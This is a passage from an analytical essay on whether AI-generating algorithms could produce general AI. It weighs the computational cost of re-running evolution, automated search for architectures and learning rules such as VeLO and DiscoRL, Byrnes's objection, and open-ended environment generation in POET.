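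The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose unpublished notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, concludes that the selection effect adds at most about six orders of magnitude. He starts from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a civilisation that expands into space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after roughly six "hard steps", each very unlikely in the time available. A search can run one Earth for longer instead of running 10^20 separate Earths. This works much better when the steps have to happen in sequence, so the search needs far fewer than 20 extra orders of magnitude.

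The reason is that the chance of completing n hard steps within a time T grows roughly as T^n, as long as the chance is small. To raise it from 1 in 10^20 to near certainty, T has to grow by a factor of about 10^(20/n):

- with 12 steps, about 50
- with 6 steps, about 2,000
- with 3 steps, about 5 million.

Hanson considers 3 to 12 steps plausible, so the adjustment is between two and seven orders of magnitude, close to Erdil's limit.

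Erdil also gives a reason to make no adjustment. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the most recent one happened around 300 million years ago, whereas the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last 10 million. This argument is stronger for a search that can start with fairly advanced animals than for the anchor as Cotra defines it, because a step 300 million years ago still falls within the 600 million years she counts.

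### What the criticisms do to the figure

Ahuja and Schmidt also discuss an estimate by Erdil, which starts from energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. Dividing this by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, gives the largest number of erasures that sunlight could power in a year. Erdil then lowers this figure because each FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems work far above the limit, and most sunlight doesn't power computation. He arrives at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

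Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body or the human brain and get upper bounds slightly below Cotra's figure. These bounds are weak grounds for lowering the anchor. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A bound of about 10^40 must therefore depend on very large further reductions, and Ahuja and Schmidt themselves warn that the whole conversion might be fundamentally flawed.

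| Criticism | Effect on Cotra's 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add the hardware for Minecraft or for an atmospheric model | Adds 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 or more, so no visible change |
| Simulate all life at the level of atoms | 10^60 |
| Start from the Earth's energy budget (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Convert that energy at human efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | At most 2 × 10^40 (body) or 6 × 10^40 (brain) |
| Correct for the selection effect (Erdil) | 10^41 to 10^47 |
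| Include the space of brain designs that evolution searched | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| Allow for the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms | Lower, by an unknown amount |

The last row comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who would cut the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%, because gradient descent works much better than evolutionary algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky would drop biological anchors altogether. He argues that progress depends on new paradigms, and that no amount of computation would have let the programs of the 1960s do what GPT-3 does. Carl Shulman replies that good algorithms tend to appear soon after there is enough computation to make them work. An AI-GA is partly a bet on both views, since it would use a lot of computation to look for a new paradigm.

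### How a search might do a million times better

The most concrete proposal for saving computation comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that computers suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that AI companies could do training runs of 10^35 FLOP. He describes five projects they might try, including a re-run of evolution called "Crystal Nights" after a short story.

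The developers build a virtual planet with better physics and graphics than any current video game. They fill it with simple creatures whose virtual genomes contain the code for their bodies and minds, and whose offspring inherit a mixture of that code. Then they let it run, for a billion simulated years if necessary. By Cotra's estimate this needs 10^41 FLOP, so they have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests several ways to do it:

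- Start with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually, which he thinks would save at least one or two orders of magnitude.
- Give the creatures advantages that biology doesn't allow. They might come back to life after dying, pass parts of their trained brains to their young, or grow large brains at no cost in food.
- Step in when evolution gets stuck. If males start competing to grow the biggest antlers, the developers can put a stop to it. They can also raise the mutation rate.
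- Reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that hand out food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle. People bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild, and he expects breeding for intelligence to be faster in the same way.

He thinks it 90% likely that at least one of his five projects would produce transformative AI within five years. That estimate covers Crystal Nights and four other projects, two of which are enlarged versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3. He also quantifies only one of the savings, so at least four orders of magnitude rest on intuition.

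A rough calculation suggests that a millionfold reduction in computation is possible in principle. Suppose a search could start with an ape from seven million years ago and simulate only the line that led to humans. Seven million years is about 2 × 10^14 seconds. If 100,000 individuals were alive at a time (a round number for illustration), each with a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be 2 × 10^34 FLOP. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude below the anchor, even with no other shortcuts. But the developers would need an artificial ape to start with, and anyone who had one would already be most of the way to general AI.

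### Closing a gap of 14 orders of magnitude

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The gap between that and the evolution anchor is

10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14, or 14.3 orders of magnitude.

The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 20 years, in the mid-2040s. Algorithms for language models have also become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching the same performance a year later takes a third as much computation. If search algorithms improved as quickly, the two rates together would give a factor of 15 (1.18 orders of magnitude) a year, and the gap would close in about 12 years, around 2037. Larger runs since September 2025 don't change these dates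 if they have only kept up with the trend.

Both dates are far too early for a search that needed 10^41 FLOP. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom thought that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law to match evolution's computation. The numbers above give a similar figure, since 14.3 orders of magnitude take 95 years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Nearly all the difference between 95 years and 20 comes from assuming that developers will keep increasing their spending, which they can't do indefinitely.

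Cotra's assumptions show how soon that limit might arrive. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, she assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years and that spending on one training run never exceeds 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With prices falling at that rate, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, so spending must rise 3.8-fold a year for computation to grow fivefold. *Examining Evolution* puts her starting point at $1 billion in 2025 and the current ceiling at about $200 billion. Spending would reach that ceiling in four years.

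By then the gap would still be 11.5 orders of magnitude. Closing it through only cheaper hardware and economic growth of about 3% a year would take more than 80 years. That estimate is optimistic, because Cotra expects the price of computation to stop falling after about 50 years. Memory is already getting cheaper more slowly than she assumed for computation. According to a comment on *Examining Evolution*, the amount of memory a dollar buys has grown by about 18% a year since 2010, while her halving time for the price of computation implies 32%.

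Power is a harder limit than money. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. The Earth would need 25,000 years to receive that much energy from the Sun. Better chips would use less, but erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit). If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, even a perfect conventional chip would need at least 3 × 10^22 joules. The world generates about 10^20 joules of electricity a year, so that would take at least three centuries of its entire output. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory get around the limit, but nobody has built one that could do this work.

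Time is a problem too, because generations have to come one after another. To fit 10^16 seconds of evolution into ten years, which is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, a simulation would have to run 30 million times faster than real time. Adding chips lets more creatures live at once, but it doesn't make each one live faster.

### Would efficiency gains carry over?

The earlier of the two dates depends on improvements measured in language models, and there is reason to doubt that a search would benefit as much. The threefold figure is the reduction in the computation a network needs to predict text equally well. Some of that reduction comes from better training data and from settings tuned for predicting text. An outer loop that searches over creatures in a simulated world can't use better text, and it also needs computation to simulate the world.

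Other kinds of AI have improved at different rates. Epoch AI notes that Cotra relied on a computer vision study that found a 44-fold gain over about six years, less than a doubling each year. She assumed even slower progress, with a doubling every two to three years. *Examining Evolution* reports that, for the evolution anchor, she allowed algorithms to improve on those of 2020 by at most five orders of magnitude. Threefold gains each year for twelve years come to 5.7 orders of magnitude, so the 2037 date assumes more progress than she thought possible in the whole century. On her own assumptions, the evolution anchor doesn't reach even odds of being affordable until about 2090.

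There is also a risk of counting the same reduction in computation twice, because better architectures and learning rules are a large part of what people mean by algorithmic efficiency and are also what an AI-GA is supposed to find. If researchers supply them by hand, the search has less left to find and needs less computation, but that reduction comes from the success of the manual approach.

Some gains from a decade of research on training should carry over to a search launched in 2030. The learners in its inner loop would probably be neural networks, so methods that train such networks with less computation would also reduce the computation each trial needs. But a threefold gain every year for 12 years is a much stronger assumption.

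### What a search could afford by 2030

Since growth in computation can't close the gap, it makes more sense to ask how much a search would have to save. In August 2024, Epoch projected that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power and the supply of chips as the tightest limits. To fit into a run of that size, a search would have to improve on evolution by a factor of

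10^41 ÷ (2 × 10^29) = 5 × 10^11,

or 11.7 orders of magnitude. If the projection is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer moves by only one. If language-model efficiency gains did carry over in full from 2025 to 2030, they would supply 2.4 of the 11.7. Kokotajlo's factor of a million would supply six more. That still leaves more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,000, and nothing in this sum allows for the possibility that the Earth was lucky.

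A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP also looks small when measured in human lifetimes. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of 32, so the run could simulate 200,000 lifetimes, perhaps 200 generations of 1,000 individuals. The calculation that began with an ape used 20 billion lifetimes. Current learning algorithms also need much more experience than people do. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and if every candidate needed that much with a network the size of a brain, the search could test only 20 candidates.

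A search could use computation more efficiently than this by doing most of its work on small learners and testing only the most promising designs at full size, provided that what works in a small network also works in a large one. It could also run its candidates in separate data centres over several years, which a single training run can't easily do, and so use perhaps ten times as much computation as such a run. But no plausible combination of these measures makes evolution from scratch feasible by 2030. A search that runs by then will have to start from something already very capable, such as a network that people designed and trained on human data.

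## Can automated search find better architectures and learning rules than people do?

An automated search can start from human designs and try to improve one component at a time, such as the architecture or the learning rule. Researchers have run such searches for years, using evolution, gradient descent or reinforcement learning as the outer loop, without a language model to suggest ideas. Some searches found designs that matched or beat the best human ones, at least on the tests the researchers chose. It is much less clear that these gains carry over to the largest models.

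### What a nested search costs

In its simplest form, the cost is

total = number of candidates × (cost of training one + cost of testing it).

Suppose a team tries 10,000 candidates, and each takes 10^22 FLOP to train and test, about a thirtieth of what GPT-3's training took. The whole search would take 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the largest published estimate for a single training run. If each candidate used as much compute as that run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the search would take 5 × 10^30 FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

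So nobody searches at full size. A team might instead train 10,000 designs in small proxy runs of 10^20 FLOP each, train the best 100 again at 10^22 each, and train the best three at 10^24 each. The stages use 10^24, 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a total of 5 × 10^24. This is a twentieth of the original 10^26, and the finalists get a hundred times more training than any candidate did before.

Candidates can also share weights. The team trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then tests each candidate with the weights it inherits. If training the large network takes 10^23 FLOP and each test takes 10^18, then evaluating 10,000 candidates takes 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Alternatively, the team can train a few hundred designs and use the results to fit a surrogate model, which predicts a design's score from its description. These predictions help the team choose which other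 designs to train.

All these methods replace the measurement the team wants with one that takes less computation, and the two can rank designs differently. Suppose design A has an error of 3.0 at 10^20 FLOP, and its error falls by 5% with each tenfold increase in computation. Design B starts at 3.1 but improves by 7% each time. A search that keeps only the leaders at 10^20 FLOP discards B. But B is ahead by 10^22, and at 10^26 it has an error of 2.0 against A's 2.2. A would need about 70 times as much computation to match it. Testing each design at several sizes and extrapolating would reveal B's advantage, but it takes more computation, and the extrapolation can also be wrong.

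A short test can also miss a learning rule that needs more training to work. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used a learning rule found by search to train agents on Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum to swing a jointed arm to a target height. After 500,000 steps, the agents almost always failed. By 4 million steps, four out of five had learned to reach the target.

### Architectures

Google researchers began the modern wave of architecture search in 2016 with reinforcement learning. A controller network proposed designs for other networks and was rewarded for their accuracy. In 2018 another Google team, led by Esteban Real, used evolution to design image classifiers. People fixed the overall plan, a stack of repeated blocks, and supplied a short list of operations for use inside each block. The evolutionary search chose the operations and how to connect them. At each step, the program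 took a random sample of its population, copied the best design in the sample with one small change, trained the copy and removed the oldest design from the population. It tried about 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics processors over about a week, and the team then enlarged the best one.

Clune cited this work to support his argument. The search had set a record on CIFAR, a benchmark of small images. When Clune was writing, it also held the record on ImageNet, where people had spent years improving designs by hand.

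The records were weaker evidence for clever search than they seemed. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar ran a random search with shared weights on two standard benchmarks and found that it did about as well as leading search methods. If random search works that well, most of the designs it could choose from must already be good. People deserve much of the credit for that, because they decided which designs to include.

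Many leading language models contain one small product of automated search, though they don't descend from these image classifiers. In 2017, Google researchers searched over activation functions, the simple formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs, and chose one they named Swish. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula. Many language models with published designs, including Meta's Llama models, use a variant of it.

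### Learning rules from scratch

The image classifiers all learned by gradient descent, which people had supplied. In AutoML-Zero (2020), Real and other Google researchers tested how much a search could do without that help. They gave it three empty functions, for setting up a model, making a prediction and learning from an example, along with basic mathematical operations such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. They used evolution to fill in the functions line by line, and scored the resulting programs on small image-classification tasks.

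The search rediscovered simple linear models, then two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, along with refinements such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. This counts as design work, since nobody had built gradient descent into it. But people had known the main ideas since the 1980s, and the search could test enough programs only because the tasks were tiny. It was a proof of concept, and leading developers aren't known to use the programs it produced.

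Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave their search more to start with. People wrote most of the agent, and the search was only for the formula for the error the agent tries to reduce. With no existing formula to build on, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning on simple control problems and grid worlds. This method, another idea from the 1980s, trains an agent's prediction of future reward to match the reward it has just received plus its prediction from the next state.

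The team then started the search from DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that had learned to play Atari video games. The search found two new rules that also worked on control problems, grid worlds and Atari games outside the training set. They resembled rules that people had recently proposed to stop agents from overestimating future rewards. Starting from a human algorithm, the search got roughly as far as human researchers had, instead of finishing decades behind them.

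### VeLO and the price of reuse

An optimiser sets how much each weight changes at each step of training. Most developers use hand-designed ones such as Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's change according to its recent gradients. In *VeLO*, Metz and Harrison (2022) trained a neural network to do this instead, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month.

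People chose the form of the optimiser, the information it received and the training tasks. The tasks included small image classifiers, language models and other networks, and the team gradually made them larger and longer. The outer loop was an evolution strategy that nudged the optimiser's weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trained networks with both versions, and moved towards the version with the lower error. Metz and Harrison reported that VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in their benchmark, and more than 16 times faster on over 14% of them.

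An independent test was much less favourable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers on four larger workloads, including image recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. They left the hand-designed optimisers at their default settings, which should have helped VeLO, but it did better on some measures and worse on others. On ImageNet, for example, its training error was more than twice Adam's, although it had the lowest error of all on held-out test images. It was also no faster at reducing training error.

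VeLO was also supposed to need no tuning, but users have to tell it how many steps training will last. Rezk and colleagues tried two values. On a task of predicting ad clicks, VeLO reached the training target in time only with the lower value, and on a task involving graphs of molecules, only with the higher one.

The case for using 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO was that many people would reuse the result. If a search uses K compute and its product saves a fraction s of later training compute, the search has saved as much as it used once people apply the product to training that would otherwise have taken K/s. If VeLO made training four times as fast as Adam does, it would save three quarters of the compute, so it would save 4,000 TPU-months after replacing Adam in about 5,300 TPU-months' worth of training. If it doesn't speed up the tasks people care about, it will never save that much.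 Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO's original benchmark was too similar to its training tasks, which is the same risk that small proxies pose.

### Rules that reinforcement learning agents can use

The strongest published result for the second pillar comes from Google DeepMind. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a search that produced rules for reinforcement learning, and they claim that these rules outperform many existing algorithms (*disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*). *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a rule found entirely in toy environments could train an agent to play Atari games to some extent.

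In the 2025 system, called DiscoRL, each agent is a neural network that outputs a choice of action and some additional predictions. Human designers normally decide what an agent should predict, such as the reward that will follow an action, but DiscoRL leaves the meaning of the additional predictions open. A separate network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's outputs. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Because the meta-network starts with random weights, its targets are useless at first.

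Many agents practise in different games at the same time, all with the same meta-network. The system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' learning, and therefore their later rewards, then adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have raised those rewards. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. People supplied the games, the rewards, the agents' design and the method for improving the meta-network. The search found what the agents should predict and how they should learn from it. Some of the predictions were of large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's actions would be.

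Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on games and 3D worlds not used in training. They added those to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. On their project page, they describe the results as better than the state of the art or competitive with it. They also found that the rule improved as they added more environments and more varied ones to the search.

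Independent tests on small problems are mixed. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks, using small networks and giving each agent 4 million steps. Mean scores over five agents were:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because DeepMind trained much larger agents on images from the games, for up to 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents read the games' memory directly. But it suggests that a ranking of learning rules can change with the size of the learner and the length of training. A team that used Gaspard's set-up to compare Disco103 with DQN might have rejected Disco103.

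*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also found no consistent winner between Disco103 and the hand-designed rules. Disco103 led on a continuous version of a ball-catching game, but DQN led on a tracking task. When Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN had been relearning from a larger stock of outdated examples, and Disco103's advantage disappeared when Luo gave both agents the same amount of stored experience.

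Luo's tests suggest that the search found a way to adapt to the size of rewards, which people usually have to build in. The rule, Disco103, keeps a memory that builds up over an agent's lifetime. With the memory intact, an agent could learn the catching game when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the agent could learn it only with multipliers from one to a thousand.

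### Cheap to find, but not in use

The DeepMind search used surprisingly little compute. According to Gaspard, the search for Disco103 ran on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. If every core had run at its peak speed of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second throughout, the total would be just under 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the largest published training run. The search kept improving a single rule while the agents were learning, so it used no compute on rejected candidates, whereas a search that trains thousands of candidates and keeps one wastes most of its compute.

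If such a rule saved even 1% of the computation in one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would save more than 150 times the computation used in the search. Yet no leading developer is publicly known to train its main models with DiscoRL or VeLO. Luo notes that language models that improve through reinforcement learning use rules such as PPO and GRPO, both designed by people. Developers keep many of their methods secret, so some may be using discovered rules.

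Developers don't use the search's results, probably because nobody has published evidence that a rule discovered in video games works better than PPO or GRPO for language models, and a failed frontier run would cost far more than the search did. The price of the search can't explain their choice. A developer could search for a rule on language models directly, but then every agent in the inner loop would be a language model, and the outer loop would have to trace the rule's effect through many updates to a very large network. Oh and colleagues already needed several special techniques to do this with agents that play games.

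### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people will remain the main designers of learning algorithms. In his 2021 post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he accepts that an automated outer loop may tune the settings of a human-written algorithm or adjust its architecture. He doubts that the loop will discover a design for general intelligence on its own, leaving programmers unable to explain why the resulting algorithm learns at all.

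He argues that automated design works best for programs that need little computation to run and are far too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs fits this description, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and nobody can write down everything a truck might look like. A learning algorithm doesn't fit, because it may need weeks on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent, that people can discover for themselves.

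The slowness also limits how much information an outer loop can gather. Byrnes expects that an early general AI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to build an understanding of the world from nothing. If each result takes that long, the outer loop will get only dozens of bits of information, which he considers too few to design an unfamiliar kind of learner.

Suppose each run takes a month. Comparing two designs a month to see which is better yields one bit each time, or 120 bits in ten years. Running 1,000 designs side by side and keeping the best yields about 10 bits a month, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. That is 1,200 bits in ten years, or about 150 characters of plain text, and each month uses 500 times as much computation as comparing two designs.

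Human researchers can learn more from a run, because they look inside the model, form a theory of what went wrong and test it on a small scale. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, also from 2021, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that the brain uses a learning algorithm people could come to understand. He thinks that once they understood it, training general AI with it might plausibly cost less than $10 million. He starts from Cotra's estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood. He thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many small studies, and believes GPT-3 had only one full-length run. An outer loop that gave 10,000 candidates a full run each would need 10^28 FLOP.

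That comparison is unfair because automated search can use small studies too. It also leaves out the effort people put in before they find the right idea, including a research field's many years of failed experiments. Human research is also a search in which most candidates fail. Byrnes's stronger point is that people can often explain why something failed, and so avoid testing many variants of it.

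Byrnes adds that a learner found by search would run slowly. For example, if its designers let it use only matrix multiplication, the search may find a way to sort a list with it, but ordinary sorting code would be much faster. He expects the total slowdown to reach several orders of magnitude. Others expect it to stay well below a factor of ten, because designers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the hardware, and the search can learn to use those operations well. The slowdown also matters less if the search writes ordinary code, as AutoML-Zero did.

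### How much of the objection survives?

One reply is that a search can start from an existing algorithm, as Co-Reyes and colleagues' search did with DQN. It then needs to supply only the improvements, which takes far fewer bits. Byrnes regards that work as an example of his own view, because by his calculation the search supplied at most 104 bits, in the form of one formula, while people wrote the many lines of code around it. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express existing algorithms, including temporal-difference learning.

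Reusing the results of a search spreads its compute over many training runs. If a search uses 10^26 FLOP and reduces training compute by 10%, it saves as much as it used after 10^27 FLOP of training, or two runs of the largest published size. Evolution could spread the compute of its search in the same way, since every animal inherits the results. But reuse doesn't address the shortage of information, and VeLO shows that the expected savings can easily disappear on new tasks.

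Searching only for the parts that people design badly deals with both problems. Reinforcement learning algorithms are a promising candidate because, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* points out, people often borrow them from other kinds of learning even though they fit poorly. Activation functions are another, since there is little theory to guide the choice and researchers can test one quickly in a small model. Byrnes would agree with most of this. But if the search only improves parts, people still have to decide which parts there are, which falls far short of Clune's proposal.

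DiscoRL is harder to fit into Byrnes's account. He wrote in 2021 that people had designed every learning algorithm anyone had heard of, and that attempts to learn one from scratch had not, as far as he knew, produced state-of-the-art results. The DeepMind team now claims such results for a rule that began as a network with random weights. How the rule works is unclear enough that Luo had to reset and transplant its memory to find out what the memory did.

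The search also had far more than dozens of bits to work with. Its outer loop used gradients, which indicate how to change every weight in the rule, and it could change the rule before an agent's life ended. According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play.

This was possible because the games gave frequent rewards, so the effect of a better rule showed up quickly. Byrnes's argument still applies to learning whose benefits appear only after months, such as building up enough knowledge of a science to make a discovery in it. An outer loop that evaluates rules over only a short period will favour those that bring quick improvements, even if they make the learner worse later. DiscoRL used only games that people had already made, but a search for a more general learner would need tasks that reward slower kinds of learning and still give the outer loop useful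 feedback early.

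## Can training environments be generated automatically and in enough variety?

Clune wants an algorithm to make the training environments because he doubts people could do it by hand. They would have to invent a huge number of environments and then find the right order for them, which may depend on what each learner can already do. Clune thinks that even with a perfect collection, picking environments at random would be too inefficient, if it worked at all.

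### Why a fixed world runs out of lessons

Self-play gives a program stronger opponents but doesn't change the game. Two copies of a program playing noughts and crosses soon draw every game, and after that they learn nothing from more computation. Go has the same limit, but programs take far longer to reach it.

Clune sees the same limit in artificial life, a field in which researchers release competing programs into a virtual world and hope for an explosion of complexity like the one on Earth. The programs evolved, but the world stayed as the researchers had built it.

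An algorithm could redesign the training environment instead, and its developers could reward it for producing intelligent learners. They would need a measure of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Even a good measure might not help. Suppose they score each environment by how well its learners do on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Early learners all guess and get about 25%, so the scores don't show which environments are better. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Then one environment teaches its learners to pick the longest answer, which raises their score to 35%. The search produces more environments like it, although the trick doesn't lead to intelligence. This makes the reward deceptive as well, and Clune considers deception the worse problem. He points out that major inventions rarely came from steady progress towards them. Microwave ovens, for example,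 came from radar research, not from attempts to heat food faster.

Clune's "target-task" approach rewards a generator for results on a chosen task. He thinks it can work when the learner is already close to the goal. For general AI, he prefers open-ended generation, which he expects to produce it eventually as the solution to some of the challenges. This avoids relying on a misleading test, but nothing guarantees that the challenges will ever require general intelligence.

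### Keeping many kinds of solution

Nobody knows which line of progress will matter, so an open-ended search has to keep many going. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search does this by ignoring the goal and rewarding any behaviour that differs from earlier ones. It has solved problems on which goal-directed searches got stuck, but it doesn't select for better versions of a behaviour.

Quality-diversity search adds that pressure. One such method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible designs into a grid and keeps the best design it finds for each square. If the aim is a fast robot and the axes are height and weight, the search returns the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one, and so on. Sometimes a small change to one robot makes it better than the robot in another square, and it takes that robot's place. Clune calls this goal switching. It lets a search that has stalled in one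 square resume from a design that evolved elsewhere.

A related method, Go-Explore, records the situations it has reached in a game, returns to them and explores from there. It greatly improved on earlier results in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever finds one. But all these methods work inside an environment that someone has already built.

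### POET, step by step

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied the same idea to the environments themselves. Clune was one of the senior authors. Their environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a flat course and pair it with an agent, a small neural network with random weights.
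2. Train each agent on its own course.
3. At intervals, copy some of the courses whose agents score at least 200 and change the copies at random, for example by making the gaps wider or the stumps higher.
4. Test an existing agent on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Give priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
5. At intervals, try the agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.
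6. Repeat from step 2. Once there are 20 active courses, retire the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

Each new course is a slightly altered version of one that some agent could already handle, so a curriculum emerges without anyone planning it. Three runs, each lasting about ten days on 256 processor cores, produced courses with much higher stumps, wider gaps and rougher ground than the standard benchmark they were based on.

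The team then tried to train new agents directly on some of POET's difficult courses, using the same optimiser. They made five attempts per course, each of up to 16,000 steps. An agent needs a score of 230 to solve a course, but the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The agents had learned to walk up to a big obstacle and stand still, because standing still lowers the score much less than falling does.

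In a stronger comparison, each agent started on flat ground and faced obstacles that gradually increased towards those of the target course. The agents got as many training steps as POET had used along the sequence of courses that led to the target. They often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two.

These comparisons favour POET because every target was a course POET had already solved. They show that direct training gets stuck on solvable courses, but they don't show that POET would reach a course picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee this. The training budget also left out the other branches POET was exploring at the same time, some of which may have supplied useful skills.

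The evidence for transfer between courses doesn't have these weaknesses. When the team switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. In one run with transfer, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy then moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up. The standing copy returned to the flat course and eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, but only on flat ground, the original agent was still kneeling and scored 309.

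### When the obstacles run out

POET described each course with a handful of numbers, such as the height of the stumps, so it could never produce an obstacle that its designers had not thought of. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at each position along the course. As evolution adds parts to the network, the network can produce increasingly complex landscapes.

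They also needed a new way to tell whether a landscape was different in a way that mattered, so they looked at how the existing agents ranked on it. An agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, and first among high stumps. A landscape that changes the agents' order probably poses a new kind of challenge. This test works for any type of environment, but it took 82% more training computation than the hand-made measure to achieve the same results on the original courses.

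To test whether the system kept inventing new challenges, the team counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent so far and that some agent eventually solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. Wang and colleagues expect that even the enhanced version will eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross.

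Its agents also tend to be specialists, each suited to particular terrain. They learned skills that direct training could not teach them, but those skills were all ways of crossing uneven ground.

### An encoding for every possible world

An encoding that only describes ground heights can't represent a door, a chessboard or a conversation. Clune calls an encoding Darwin Complete if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any program. His candidate was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data for another network. A recurrent version could in theory produce anything from labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and smell.

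*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In each round, a generator produced artificial images with labels, and a new learner trained on them for 32 steps of 128 images each. The team then tested the learner on real digits and traced its errors back through all 32 steps to work out how to change the generator. After about 2,000 rounds, or an hour on one graphics processor, learners trained on the artificial images were much more accurate than learners given the same number of steps on real ones. Clune says learning was four times faster.

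Clune describes the generated images as completely unrecognisable. Such and colleagues report that this was true of the images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but that the digits were often recognisable, though unrealistic.

This is target-task generation, and all the knowledge in the artificial images comes from the real digits used to train and test the generator. Compressing a large dataset into a short training run can save computation in an outer loop. When Such and colleagues used the generator to screen 800 network designs, the search took 0.67 days on a graphics processor instead of 10 and found a design with about the same final error. But a learner can't learn anything from a generator trained this way that the target task doesn't test.

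A network's ability to express every environment also doesn't help a search algorithm find the useful ones. Almost all of the network's possible outputs are meaningless, and Clune concedes that the encoding may be too expressive to search. He suggests restricting it to worlds with our laws of physics, which would give up some generality to make the search manageable.

### XLand

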